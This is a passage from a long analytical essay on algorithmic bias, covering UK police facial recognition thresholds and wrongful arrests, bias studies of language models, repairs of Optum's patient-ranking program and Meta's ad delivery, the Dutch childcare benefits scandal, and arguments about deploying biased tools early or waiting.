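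Wilding and Booth's news report, *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, gives false positive rates at one threshold setting of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. In 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, the software would wrongly suggest someone about 4 times if the people were white, 400 if Asian and 550 if black. According to an archived press report in the AI Incident Database, these rates come from a lower setting. They may therefore overstate the gap in ordinary use, but the Home Office and police chiefs have refused to disclose the current threshold.

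Police leaders had learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order a month later. Wilding and Boffey do not say how many of the lost leads would have pointed to the right person, so it is unclear how many fewer crimes police would have solved with the higher threshold.

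In this case, a setting that would have reduced the bias was already available, but users rejected it because it made the tool less productive. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* also reports that the database used version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current, and quotes Cognitec as saying that later upgrades had "significantly minimized" bias. If Cognitec is right, the technology had improved, but the public was still subject to the older version.

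The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, which it chose partly through its own tests of the bidders. It says the new algorithm can run at settings with no significant differences between groups, and it planned to start trials in early 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) recounts a November 2026 report in which the police inspectorate found that the algorithm it had examined was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The inspectors also found officers uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

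*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites the inspectorate's figures for the year to March 2026. There were 291,341 searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is much closer to the 56% under the loose threshold than to the 14% under the strict one. Forces had probably not gone back to the strict threshold, although a change in the pictures they uploaded could also have raised the figure.

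Cameras that scan passers-by have had similar problems. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth describe research that found the force's cameras were significantly more likely to identify black people than people of other ethnic groups. In November 2026, the government promised new legislation and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*.

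### Wrongful arrests over the same years

By March 2026, police in the United States had arrested the wrong person after a false match in at least nine documented cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most of those arrested were black. In 2020 police arrested Christopher Gatlin for assaulting a security guard, after a program matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was visibly not pregnant. More recently, a white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been, and lost her home because she could not pay her bills.

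As of November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. Thames Valley Police then arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian heritage, for a burglary in a city 100 miles from his home. Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him and had no beard. The force held him for almost ten hours. It later told him that bias in the software may have played a part, but that an officer had also compared the pictures and thought they matched. Wilding and Booth mention another case, where South Wales Police paid damages to a black man it had held for 13 hours.

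These cases show that wrongful arrests continued while the algorithms improved, but they don't show whether the risk per search fell. Measuring that would require counts of all searches and all wrongful arrests. The nine American cases are only the ones that came to light, and police use of the technology has grown. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with its help in their first five years of using it. Even if a few more cases become known, the risk per search could have fallen a lot or not at all.

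Laboratory tests may also overstate progress in actual use. NIST's demographic tests don't include surveillance pictures like the one that led police to Gatlin, and even a modest change in conditions can make an algorithm much less accurate. The best algorithm for matching mugshots missed about one true match in 500, but it missed about one in 30 when it had to match pictures from a kiosk to visa photographs. Some evidence suggests that differences between groups also grow as the pictures get worse. If so, bias is largest in the cases where a false match does the most damage and which researchers have measured least.

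A better algorithm would not have prevented all of these arrests. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams even though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim first described. The victim had picked him out of a photo line-up after the software suggested him. People also find it harder to recognise faces of other races than faces of their own, so a person checking the match can repeat the software's mistake.

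### Language models

No laboratory has run the same private test on each new language model over many years, as NIST has done for face recognition. The evidence on language models comes from separate studies, most of which tested whichever models were available at the time.

The most favourable early evidence came from OpenAI, which published a study in October 2024 of whether ChatGPT answered people differently depending on their names. Its researchers gave several generations of models the same requests from users with different names, then had another model judge whether the answers differed in a way that reflected a harmful stereotype. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did worst. All the newer ones showed such stereotypes in fewer than 1% of cases in every kind of task. The study is one of the few direct comparisons between generations, and it supports Moschella's forecast. But OpenAI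 was testing its own product, and the study looked at the wording of answers to users, which is quite different from how a model judges a job applicant or a defendant.

Studies of such judgments suggest the opposite. The dialect study by Hofmann and colleagues, also from 2024, compared models of different sizes. The larger ones expressed less open prejudice about African Americans, but their hidden prejudice against speakers of African American English was no weaker and tended to be stronger. A test that measured only open prejudice would therefore have shown steady improvement as the models grew.

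Marin-Llobet and colleagues argued in July 2026 that this is the general pattern and that bias "intensifies across model generations". They cite five studies, including the dialect study and the association study by Bai and colleagues. A third, by two of the commentary's authors and a colleague, found that models choose people partly by face shape, as if it showed how trustworthy or competent they were. The other two concern the gap between what models say about groups and what they associate with them, and the preferences that models form among invented groups.

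The five studies make it hard to believe that hidden bias fades by itself, but they are weaker evidence that it consistently grows. A larger model is not necessarily a later one, and developers change the data and training between versions as well as the size. Two of the studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so they could not have included any of the models that people use now. The commentary's proposal for a public register also suggests that the question is unsettled. The register would record how successive models perform on the same set of indirect tests and whether they are getting better or worse, so nobody would need to infer the trend from five separate experiments.

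Research on CV screening has the same problem. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan used three language models to match more than 500 CVs with job descriptions, changing only the names. The models preferred CVs with names typical of white people in 85% of tests and CVs with women's names in only 11%. A year later, Karvonen and Marks found that chatbots given realistic hiring instructions favoured black applicants and women. But the two studies used different models and set them different tasks. Wilson and Caliskan's models ranked documents by how similar their numerical representations were, while the chatbots read each application and decided whether to offer an interview. Either difference could account for the whole reversal, so the results don't show that bias shrank and then overshot.

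Developers often publish scores on question sets such as BBQ when they release a model, which at least lets readers compare models on the same questions. But models with good scores have still shown bias in indirect tests, so steadily improving scores may mean only that the question sets no longer detect the remaining bias.

New abilities can also bring new biases. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite experiments in which language models preferred text written by language models to text written by people. They argue that this preference probably didn't come from the training data. An employer who uses a chatbot to read cover letters might therefore put applicants who wrote their own at a disadvantage, a bias nobody would have thought to test for five years earlier.

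The commentary also argues that bias could accumulate if people copy a biased system's preferences and their decisions enter the records and text from which later models learn. In one set of hiring experiments, people who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. The commentary offers no measurement of whether such decisions go on to affect later models. The experiments also suggest a possible problem with gradual correction. Reducing a severe bias to a moderate one could make people less likely to notice it, so the harm might fall by less than the bias does.

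### What caused the improvements

The follow-up to *Gender Shades* offers the clearest evidence that publicity worked. Microsoft and IBM mentioned the original study when they announced their new versions, and the companies it had named ended up with much smaller gaps than Amazon, which had comparable resources. If industry-wide progress were the cause, Amazon should have benefited too. The comparison isn't conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and both may have been improving from an even worse position. But a company that halves its gap within months of receiving a critical report could probably have done so earlier.

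More varied training data appears to have been an important part of the remedy. Microsoft rebalanced its data, and IBM and Kairos also emphasised the need for diverse data. Some Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which fits this explanation because their developers probably trained them on more such faces. But balanced data does not always produce equal results. One collection contained equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures. Some of the remaining differences may come from hairstyles or lighting that suits lighter skin.

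Collecting the missing faces can wrong people in another way. After the 2018 audit, IBM built a more diverse collection from photographs people had posted on Flickr, without asking whether they wanted their photographs used to train face recognition.

Regular public testing seems to have helped as well. The chief scientist who spoke to the Federation of American Scientists said NIST's evaluations had shown his company differences between racial groups that it then worked to reduce. This is one company's account, and participation is voluntary, so the companies that submit their algorithms may be the ones most willing to fix them. Their mixed record also suggests that publishing a score is not always enough. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in a related technology, software that estimates a person's age, both errors and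 differences between groups were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026. Better technology and public testing arrived together there too, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

The British case shows how the commercial incentives that Moschella relies on can fail. The customers were police forces, which wanted leads. The people at risk from a false match were not customers and did not know about the problem. Neither did the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier. The Home Office did use its power as a buyer when it chose a replacement, but it had commissioned the independent test first. Without that test, it would have had little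 basis for demanding a fairer product.

Legal and political pressure has more often changed who uses face recognition than how well it works. Federal regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using it in stores for five years, after false matches led staff to confront and search customers, including an 11-year-old girl. During the racial equality protests of June 2020, IBM left the business, while Amazon and Microsoft said they would pause sales to police. These steps may have prevented some harm, but they cannot explain why any algorithm's error rate fell.

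For language models, the causes are harder to trace. OpenAI's study of names found that the training after a model's initial training on text had reduced harmful stereotypes, so at least some of the progress was deliberate. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because developers keep their training data private and withdraw old models. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to preserve retired models and to give researchers copies from successive stages of training. Researchers could then test an old model and its successor on the same CVs and find out at which stage any difference arose.

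## Correcting a deployed system, and who is harmed meanwhile

Even if later systems are fairer, somebody still has to repair the ones already in use. That means noticing the bias, collecting evidence, finding the cause, changing the system, checking the change and making amends to the people the old version harmed. Different people often handle these tasks, and a repair can stall at any step.

### From suspicion to repair

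Suppose the supermarket's tool rejects too many qualified applicants from group B. The applicants would struggle to notice, because a rejection email rarely mentions software and an applicant doesn't know whom the chain interviewed instead. A right to be notified or to appeal may help an applicant question her own result, but one result doesn't reveal a pattern. The chain's recruiters might see that nearly everyone they interview comes from group A, but they could assume that most applicants did too. Journalists and researchers uncovered several of the biases described so far, but they can investigate only a few systems.

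Anyone who suspects a bias then needs evidence. The chain has the applications, but it may never have asked applicants their race. Some companies estimate race from surnames and postcodes, which tends to make the gap look smaller. In the earlier example, if the estimate misclassifies a fifth of each group as the other, the selection rates appear to be about 48% and 35% instead of 52% and 31%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.74. An outsider, who has no applications to analyse, can submit fictitious ones, sue for access to the records, or persuade a regulator to demand them.

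Finding the cause of a disparity usually requires access to the model, its training data and its labels, which suppliers tend to treat as trade secrets. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, observe that outside researchers can document a disparity but often have to guess its cause. Suppliers may not know the cause either. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, warns that some systems are opaque even to their developers.

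The chain can move the threshold, overrule the tool or stop using it, but normally only the supplier can retrain the model. The supplier may hesitate to change a model it also sells to other employers. After any correction, somebody has to repeat the original measurement on new applicants, which takes the same kind of data that was hard to get before.

Making amends is the easiest step to skip, because the new version works without it. The chain would have to run its old applications through the repaired tool and contact the people the tool now recommends. If the chain deletes applications after six months, it can't find anyone it rejected more than six months ago, and other people will have those jobs by then.

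### The patient-ranking algorithm

Most of these steps went well for the American health program that used spending as a stand-in for sickness. Hospitals used it to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

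Unlike most outside investigators, Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues had access to the program's inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, along with medical records for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

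The program didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. But care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest possible reasons including poverty, doctors' prejudices and black patients' lower trust in the health system.

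To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new programs, again without using race, and changed only what each one predicted.

| Program trained to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
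| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The program trained on illness selected patients who accounted for less of the spending but more of the sickness. The share of selected patients who were black nearly doubled.

The researchers took their results to the maker, Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth. Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and found the same bias. At equal scores, black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost label with a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

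Optum nevertheless called the study's conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, because hospitals were meant to combine the cost score with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. The enrolment records give this defence little support. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. By the researchers' test, that difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

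A day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth, asking it to show that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* (Becker's Hospital Review). In the letter, they called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", as *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* (Fox 5 NY) reports.

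The 84% reduction came from a test on stored records, and the researchers hoped to include the improvement in a future version. Their article doesn't establish when hospitals received it or how black patients fared afterwards. Routine checks would answer such questions, but *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that researchers had still not agreed on a quantitative method for these checks.

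### Counting the people harmed before a repair

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what a delay costs:

interim harm = people judged per month × excess rate of wrong decisions × months until repair.

The excess rate is the share of decisions that the biased system gets wrong and its replacement would get right. The hospital's records contain 100,009 yearly scores from 2013 to 2015, or about 2,778 a month. The program selected the top 3% of scores, and the black share of that group was 28.8 percentage points lower than in the fairer simulation. The excess rate is therefore 3% × 28.8%, or about 0.86%.

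That simulation relied on patients' actual health, which is not available to any program in advance. A more realistic comparison is between the researchers' own cost and illness programs.

| | Simulation using actual health | Program trained on illness |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of the top 3%, before and after | 17.7% and 46.5% | 14.1% and 26.7% |
| Excess rate | 0.86% | 0.38% |
| Black patients passed over per month | 24 | 10.5 |
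| Over three years | 864 | 378 |

These are counts of yearly scores, so a patient the program passed over three years in a row counts three times. Being selected also didn't guarantee a place, since enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the records. On the other hand, the counts cover only one hospital, and the study didn't appear until October 2019. If the hospital kept using the program the same way until then, the simulation implies about 1,100 more cases.

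The formula also shows which delay harms more people. Suppose the supermarket's tool wrongly rejects 50 more people a month than a repaired version would. If the chain takes 18 months to notice and another two to fix the tool, 1,000 more people are wrongly rejected. Halving the repair time would spare 50 of them, while halving the time it takes to notice would spare 450.

The excess rate is negative if the tool's replacement would be a recruiter who makes more mistakes.

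### Facebook's job adverts

Facebook's delivery of job adverts is a harder case, because the people affected can't tell that they were. A woman who never sees an advert for a mechanic's job doesn't know she missed it.

An employer writes a job advert and chooses its audience, but Facebook decides who in that audience sees it. Facebook runs an automatic auction for each advertising space on a person's screen. The winner depends on the bids and on how relevant Facebook predicts each advert will be to that person. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on adverts to test whether this process could favour one group when the advertiser did not.

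Job adverts with the same target audience reached different groups of people. The audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% black for taxi jobs. Budget also affected who saw an advert. The audience for an identical advert was more than 55% male on a very low budget and less than 45% male on a high one, apparently because other advertisers bid more for women's attention.

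The researchers also traced part of the cause from outside Facebook. They made adverts with pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square, though software could still read them. Facebook delivered these adverts differently depending on the hidden picture. Users could not have been reacting to it, so Facebook's automated prediction must have produced the difference.

The experiments covered only the researchers' own adverts, so they don't show how skewed job adverts are in general. The researchers also had to infer viewers' race, because Facebook didn't report it. Still, the experiments provided some evidence that Facebook's delivery system contributed to discrimination. The company had recently said that the US housing department had "no evidence" of this.

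American authorities acted on housing first. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and settled the case. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. The money went to the United States government, not to people who had missed adverts. Meta also agreed to build a correction system, under court oversight until June 2026.

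The system compares the people eligible to see an advert with the people who receive it. If *e* is a group's share of the eligible audience and *d* its share of the advert's views, the gap is

gap = ½ × Σ |*e* − *d*|.

If men and women are each half of the eligible audience but men get 40% of the views and women 60%, the gap is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. When a gap opens, the system adjusts Meta's bids to send more of the later views to the group that has had too few. By the end of 2023, more than four and a half years after the 2019 experiments, Meta had to keep the gap at or below 10% for 91.7% of the larger housing adverts when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race.

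An outside firm checks Meta's compliance, but Meta pays the firm and supplies the figures, so Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran their own test in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They placed 36 pairs of adverts and labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switched the correction on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the gap was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it.

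This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's target for each group and used the average result of the corrected adverts instead. Corrected adverts naturally fall close to their own average. The test still shows that the correction changed who saw the adverts and made the results more consistent.

Meta had voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit adverts, where it seems to have done much less. An advert for a hair product reached an audience that was 60–65% black without the correction and 43–44% black when labelled as housing. When it was labelled as a job or credit advert, the audience was still 55–60% black. The researchers tested only one advert this way, but the difference was consistent across three audiences.

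On average, the correction also reduced the number of people an advert reached by 9.8% and raised the advertiser's cost per person reached by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair advert, fewer people in both groups saw it, a case of levelling down. The settlement allows this because it counts views rather than people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would pass. Imana and colleagues found that dividing an advert's budget between groups reached more people in every group for less money, so the extra cost came from Meta's design.

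The campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook in Britain in 2021 without targeting either sex. According to BusinessLive's *Facebook targets ads along gender lines, Global Witness asserts* (2021), men made up 96% of the people who saw the advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the one for pilots. Women made up 95% of those who saw the childcare advert and 77% of those who saw the one for psychologists. Facebook replied that it tries to show people the adverts that will interest them most.

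Global Witness found similar patterns in later tests in six countries, and complaints followed in the Netherlands and France. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex. According to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. This eases the problem of secrecy, because the company that holds the data has to produce it or lose the case. The institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it finds.

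France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 and recommended measures to make job adverts non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the ruling the next month, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). In an earlier statement quoted in MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the company said it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. That doesn't address the complaint, because the tests had used no gender targeting.

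Private groups can also sue. In July 2025 a court in Washington, D.C., let a case about Meta's delivery of college adverts go ahead, without yet deciding whether the allegations were true. Brody (2025), who once led the legal team behind the case, argues in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* that state law can fill the gap as federal enforcement weakens. He also cites an experiment in which the same job adverts produced a significant gender skew on Facebook but not on LinkedIn, which suggests that online advertising can avoid the skew.

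The two repairs differed partly because of how they affected each company's business. Optum's customers wanted to find sick patients, so a better label improved the product. Meta's advertisers pay to reach people who are likely to click, and a correction that overrides Meta's predictions of who will click makes the product more expensive.

### Harm that a repair cannot undo

The interim-harm formula counts every wrong decision equally, but some are much easier to reverse than others. An insurer whose program overcharges 1,000 customers can refund them with interest if it has kept its records. If a skin-cancer app wrongly reassures 1,000 people, a better version cannot help those whose cancer has already spread. The app's maker can still warn the others, so how soon it reaches each person matters as well as how soon it fixes the software.

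Many harms can be only partly undone. A patient whom the health program passed over one year could be selected the next, but untreated illness can do permanent damage before then. Among patients with equal scores, black patients had worse blood pressure and blood sugar than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate from other research that differences of this size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. Those figures describe how ill the patients were, not how many deaths the program caused. Similarly, a court can award money to someone jailed after a wrongful arrest, but it can't give back the months they lost.

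The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that harm can continue long after a correction. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded that they repay one or more full years of childcare allowance because of small errors, such as a missing document. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes.

An algorithm was part of this. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk model that the tax office used from 2013 to decide which applications its staff should check. The model treated not being Dutch as a sign of risk, and staff who received a high-risk case were not told why the model had chosen it.

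The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised victims at least €30,000 each, but many families waited years for a full assessment of their losses. Authorities had also placed more than 1,600 children from affected families in care, according to Statistics Netherlands, although its comparison with similar families did not find that the scandal had made removal more likely.

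The algorithm was not the only cause of the disaster. Wrongful demands began years before the model was introduced, and officials also launched investigations themselves, targeting all the clients of a suspected childcare agency. The model influenced whom the tax office checked, but the size of the demands came from a harsh reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but a parent who had made a small mistake would still have had to repay everything.

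## The arguments for deploying early, for waiting and for not building

An employer that holds back a biased tool still has to choose whom to interview. The delay protects applicants only if whoever chooses in the meantime does better than the tool. Suppose 10,000 qualified people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for jobs in an industry each year.

| Illustrative example | Qualified A applicants wrongly rejected | Qualified B applicants wrongly rejected | Gap | Total wrongly rejected per year |
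|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 5,000 |
| Tool 1 | 10% | 24% | 14 points | 3,400 |
| Tool 2 | 10% | 36% | 26 points | 4,600 |

Tool 1 helps both groups, although it widens the gap between them from 10 points to 14. Delaying it by a year means employers turn away 600 more qualified people from group B and 1,000 more from group A. Deploying Tool 2, however, leads employers to turn away 600 more qualified people from group B each year. But it still makes fewer mistakes in total than the human screeners, so an employer that looks only at overall accuracy would buy it.

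### People as the alternative

In his essay for ITIF, Moschella argues that AI systems only have to be less biased than the available alternative, and he expects that they usually will be. He says human experts are unreliable because of habits such as trusting their gut feeling and resisting any admission of error.

Mullainathan adds that algorithms are easier to examine than people. His experiment with fictitious résumés could not show which employers were at fault, but his team could test what the patient-ranking program would do with each of a very large number of patients. People's explanations of their own behaviour shift, and training them to overcome unconscious bias has had modest effects at best. He recalls a childhood family portrait in which the faces were barely visible because the equipment had been set up for white skin. He writes that such a camera is much easier to fix than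 a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people. In Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, he says that each discovery of a biased algorithm should make people worry even more about human decisions.

This argument assumes that somebody can inspect the algorithm, but outsiders rarely can. Cathy O'Neil told Axios that the real problem was that citizens lacked the power to examine these systems at all. The tool may also be more biased than the people it replaces. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite studies in which language models showed stronger biases than the people who produced their training text. Few of those studies compared a model with the particular people it would replace, which is the comparison an employer needs.

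*Why AI bias may be easier to fix than humanity's*, a 2023 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, is optimistic about fixing AI and argues that there is no reason for a pause, but it also calls for developers to test a system's outcomes before anyone uses it. Such testing would require central databases of sensitive facts such as race, health and income, which many people would not want to exist.

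### The New York bail study

The best-known comparison of an algorithm with human decision-makers concerns bail. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Mullainathan and colleagues trained a program to predict this from the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race. They had data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained the program on 443,751 cases, tested it on another 110,938 and set some aside for a final check.

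Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

Nobody knows whether the people in jail would have come back to court, just as an employer doesn't know how its rejected applicants would have worked out. The researchers avoided part of this problem by comparing judges. Within a courthouse, cases reached judges more or less at random, but the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants and the next fifth released 6.6 points fewer. If the stricter judges had been jailing people in order of risk, the extra people they jailed would all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The stricter judges had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient ones, a reduction the program could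 have achieved by jailing an extra 2.8% of defendants instead of 6.6%. This comparison only considers jailing more of the people the lenient judges released, so it doesn't require guessing how the people those judges jailed would have behaved.

The headline figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the program ranked all defendants and released those with the lowest risk. The researchers assumed that defendants whom judges had jailed would, if released, miss court as often as similar defendants whom judges had released.

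| | Judges | Program, same number jailed | Program, same number of missed court dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of defendants jailed | 26.4% | 26.4% | 15.4% |
| Missed court dates, as a share of all defendants | 11.3% | about 8.5% | 11.3% |

The city could have had about 25% fewer missed court dates or 42% fewer people in jail. The researchers call missed court dates "crime", which makes their claim of 25% less crime easy to misread. With the same number of people in jail, rearrests would have fallen by 11%.

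Black and Hispanic people made up 88.9% of those judges jailed and 90.1% of those the program jailed. When the researchers stopped the program from jailing more people from either group than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage. Other versions reduced the minority share of the jail population and still led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' decisions did.

One objection is that judges see things the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recalculated their results under the extreme assumption that everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court. The program still achieved about 58% of the original reduction in missed court dates and 44% of the reduction in jailing. They also trained a second program to imitate the judges. It did better than the judges, which suggests that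 whatever they saw in the courtroom misled them more than it helped.

A more serious objection to the simulation is that the researchers assumed judges would follow every recommendation. They pointed out that only a trial could show what would really happen. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, note that people frequently override such recommendations, and that it is unclear whether doing so adds useful knowledge or brings back human bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants. Adding a risk score lowered the chance that they would imprison an affluent defendant from 59.5% to 44.4%, and raised the chance for a relatively poor one from 45.8% to 61.2%.

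Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the exercise with 151,461 defendants from 40 large urban counties, this time predicting rearrests as well as missed court dates. The gains were smaller, at 19% fewer failures or 25% fewer people in jail. They are also less certain, because they rely partly on arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that arrests depend on where people live as well as on what they do. The New York result is less affected, since a court records a missed date wherever the defendant lives.

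Ashesh Rambachan later studied New York City's judges with a different method and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting risk, as Courthouse News reported. Together the two studies are strong evidence that many judges misjudge risk, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a city gave its judges a program.

### The cost of delay

When a system hands out help, delay can do harm even if the system treats every group alike. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, model an agency that has a fixed budget and learns more each month about who needs help. Suppose it wants to prevent evictions, and its aid always works. If a tenant has a chance *p* of losing her home each month, the benefit of helping her in month *t* of a period that ends in month *T* is

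*u* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T* − *t*),

which is the chance that she would otherwise lose her home before the period ends. For a tenant with a monthly risk of 20%, over six months, the benefit is 74% at the start and 49% after three months. By then, about half of such tenants have already lost their homes. An agency that helped 100 of them at once would prevent 74 evictions, while one that waited three months and then helped everyone left would prevent 25.

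The extra data may not improve the agency's choices. Tenants at very high risk are the easiest to identify, but they drop out first, leaving those who are harder to rank. Shirali and colleagues prove that waiting helps less when risks are very unequal or the budget is large.

However, the agency waits for more information about individuals, not for engineers to remove a bias, and it helps nobody while it waits. In the model, tenants with the same risk are equally likely to give warning signs. If tenants from one group gave fewer signs at the same risk, early aid would tend to miss them. The result therefore applies much better to a new benefit that uses an unbiased prediction than to a hiring tool, which replaces people who already make hiring decisions.

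### Learning from use

OpenAI favors iterative deployment because it believes developers can learn only so much in the laboratory. In 2019 the company held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for several months because it feared misuse. In a later statement on safety, it linked that degree of caution to the expectation that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. OpenAI now expects a series of steps and says that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

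The argument for deploying early is partly right about bias, since some faults in a hiring tool appear only when real applicants and recruiters use it. But the developer learns from these faults only if it hears about the harm. Someone who gets an offensive answer from a chatbot can see it and complain, while a qualified applicant rejected by a hiring tool usually doesn't know that the tool made a mistake.

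An employer can also learn a good deal without using the tool to make decisions. It could run the tool on real applications for six months while its screeners keep making the decisions, then compare the groups' selection rates for each position. This wouldn't show how recruiters respond to the scores, but a small trial could. If the industry tried Tool 2 on 5% of applicants for a year, it would wrongly reject about 30 more qualified people from group B than the screeners would have, compared with 600 more if it used the tool on all applicants.

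### When a tool is fair enough

A developer who waits until nobody can call a tool unfair will never deploy it, because measures of fairness conflict. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court choosing among three programs for scoring defendants' risk, all open to criticism. Option A is fairly accurate but more often exaggerates the risk of black and male defendants. Option B makes errors equally often for every group but makes slightly more errors overall. Option C matches A's accuracy and B's equal error rates but needs more sensitive personal data.

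Bambauer and Zarsky complain that governments refuse to rank these values in advance and then condemn whichever one a developer has sacrificed. One of their examples comes from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which cited a lender that charged graduates of a historically black university more. The underlying study used three fictional borrowers who differed only in their university: Howard, New Mexico State or New York University. The University of Idaho is mostly white and admits students with credentials similar to Howard's. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the accusation of racial bias would hold if Idaho graduates got the same price as Howard graduates, which can't be determined from the study's three borrowers.

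They propose that where the law sets no clear priority, a tool should count as fair enough if its makers weighed the trade-offs carefully. They don't extend this to needless faults. The patient-ranking program had one such fault, its use of spending as a stand-in for sickness, which its maker could probably repair without making the program less fair in some other way. It therefore seems reasonable for developers to repair such faults before release and then choose openly among the trade-offs that remain.

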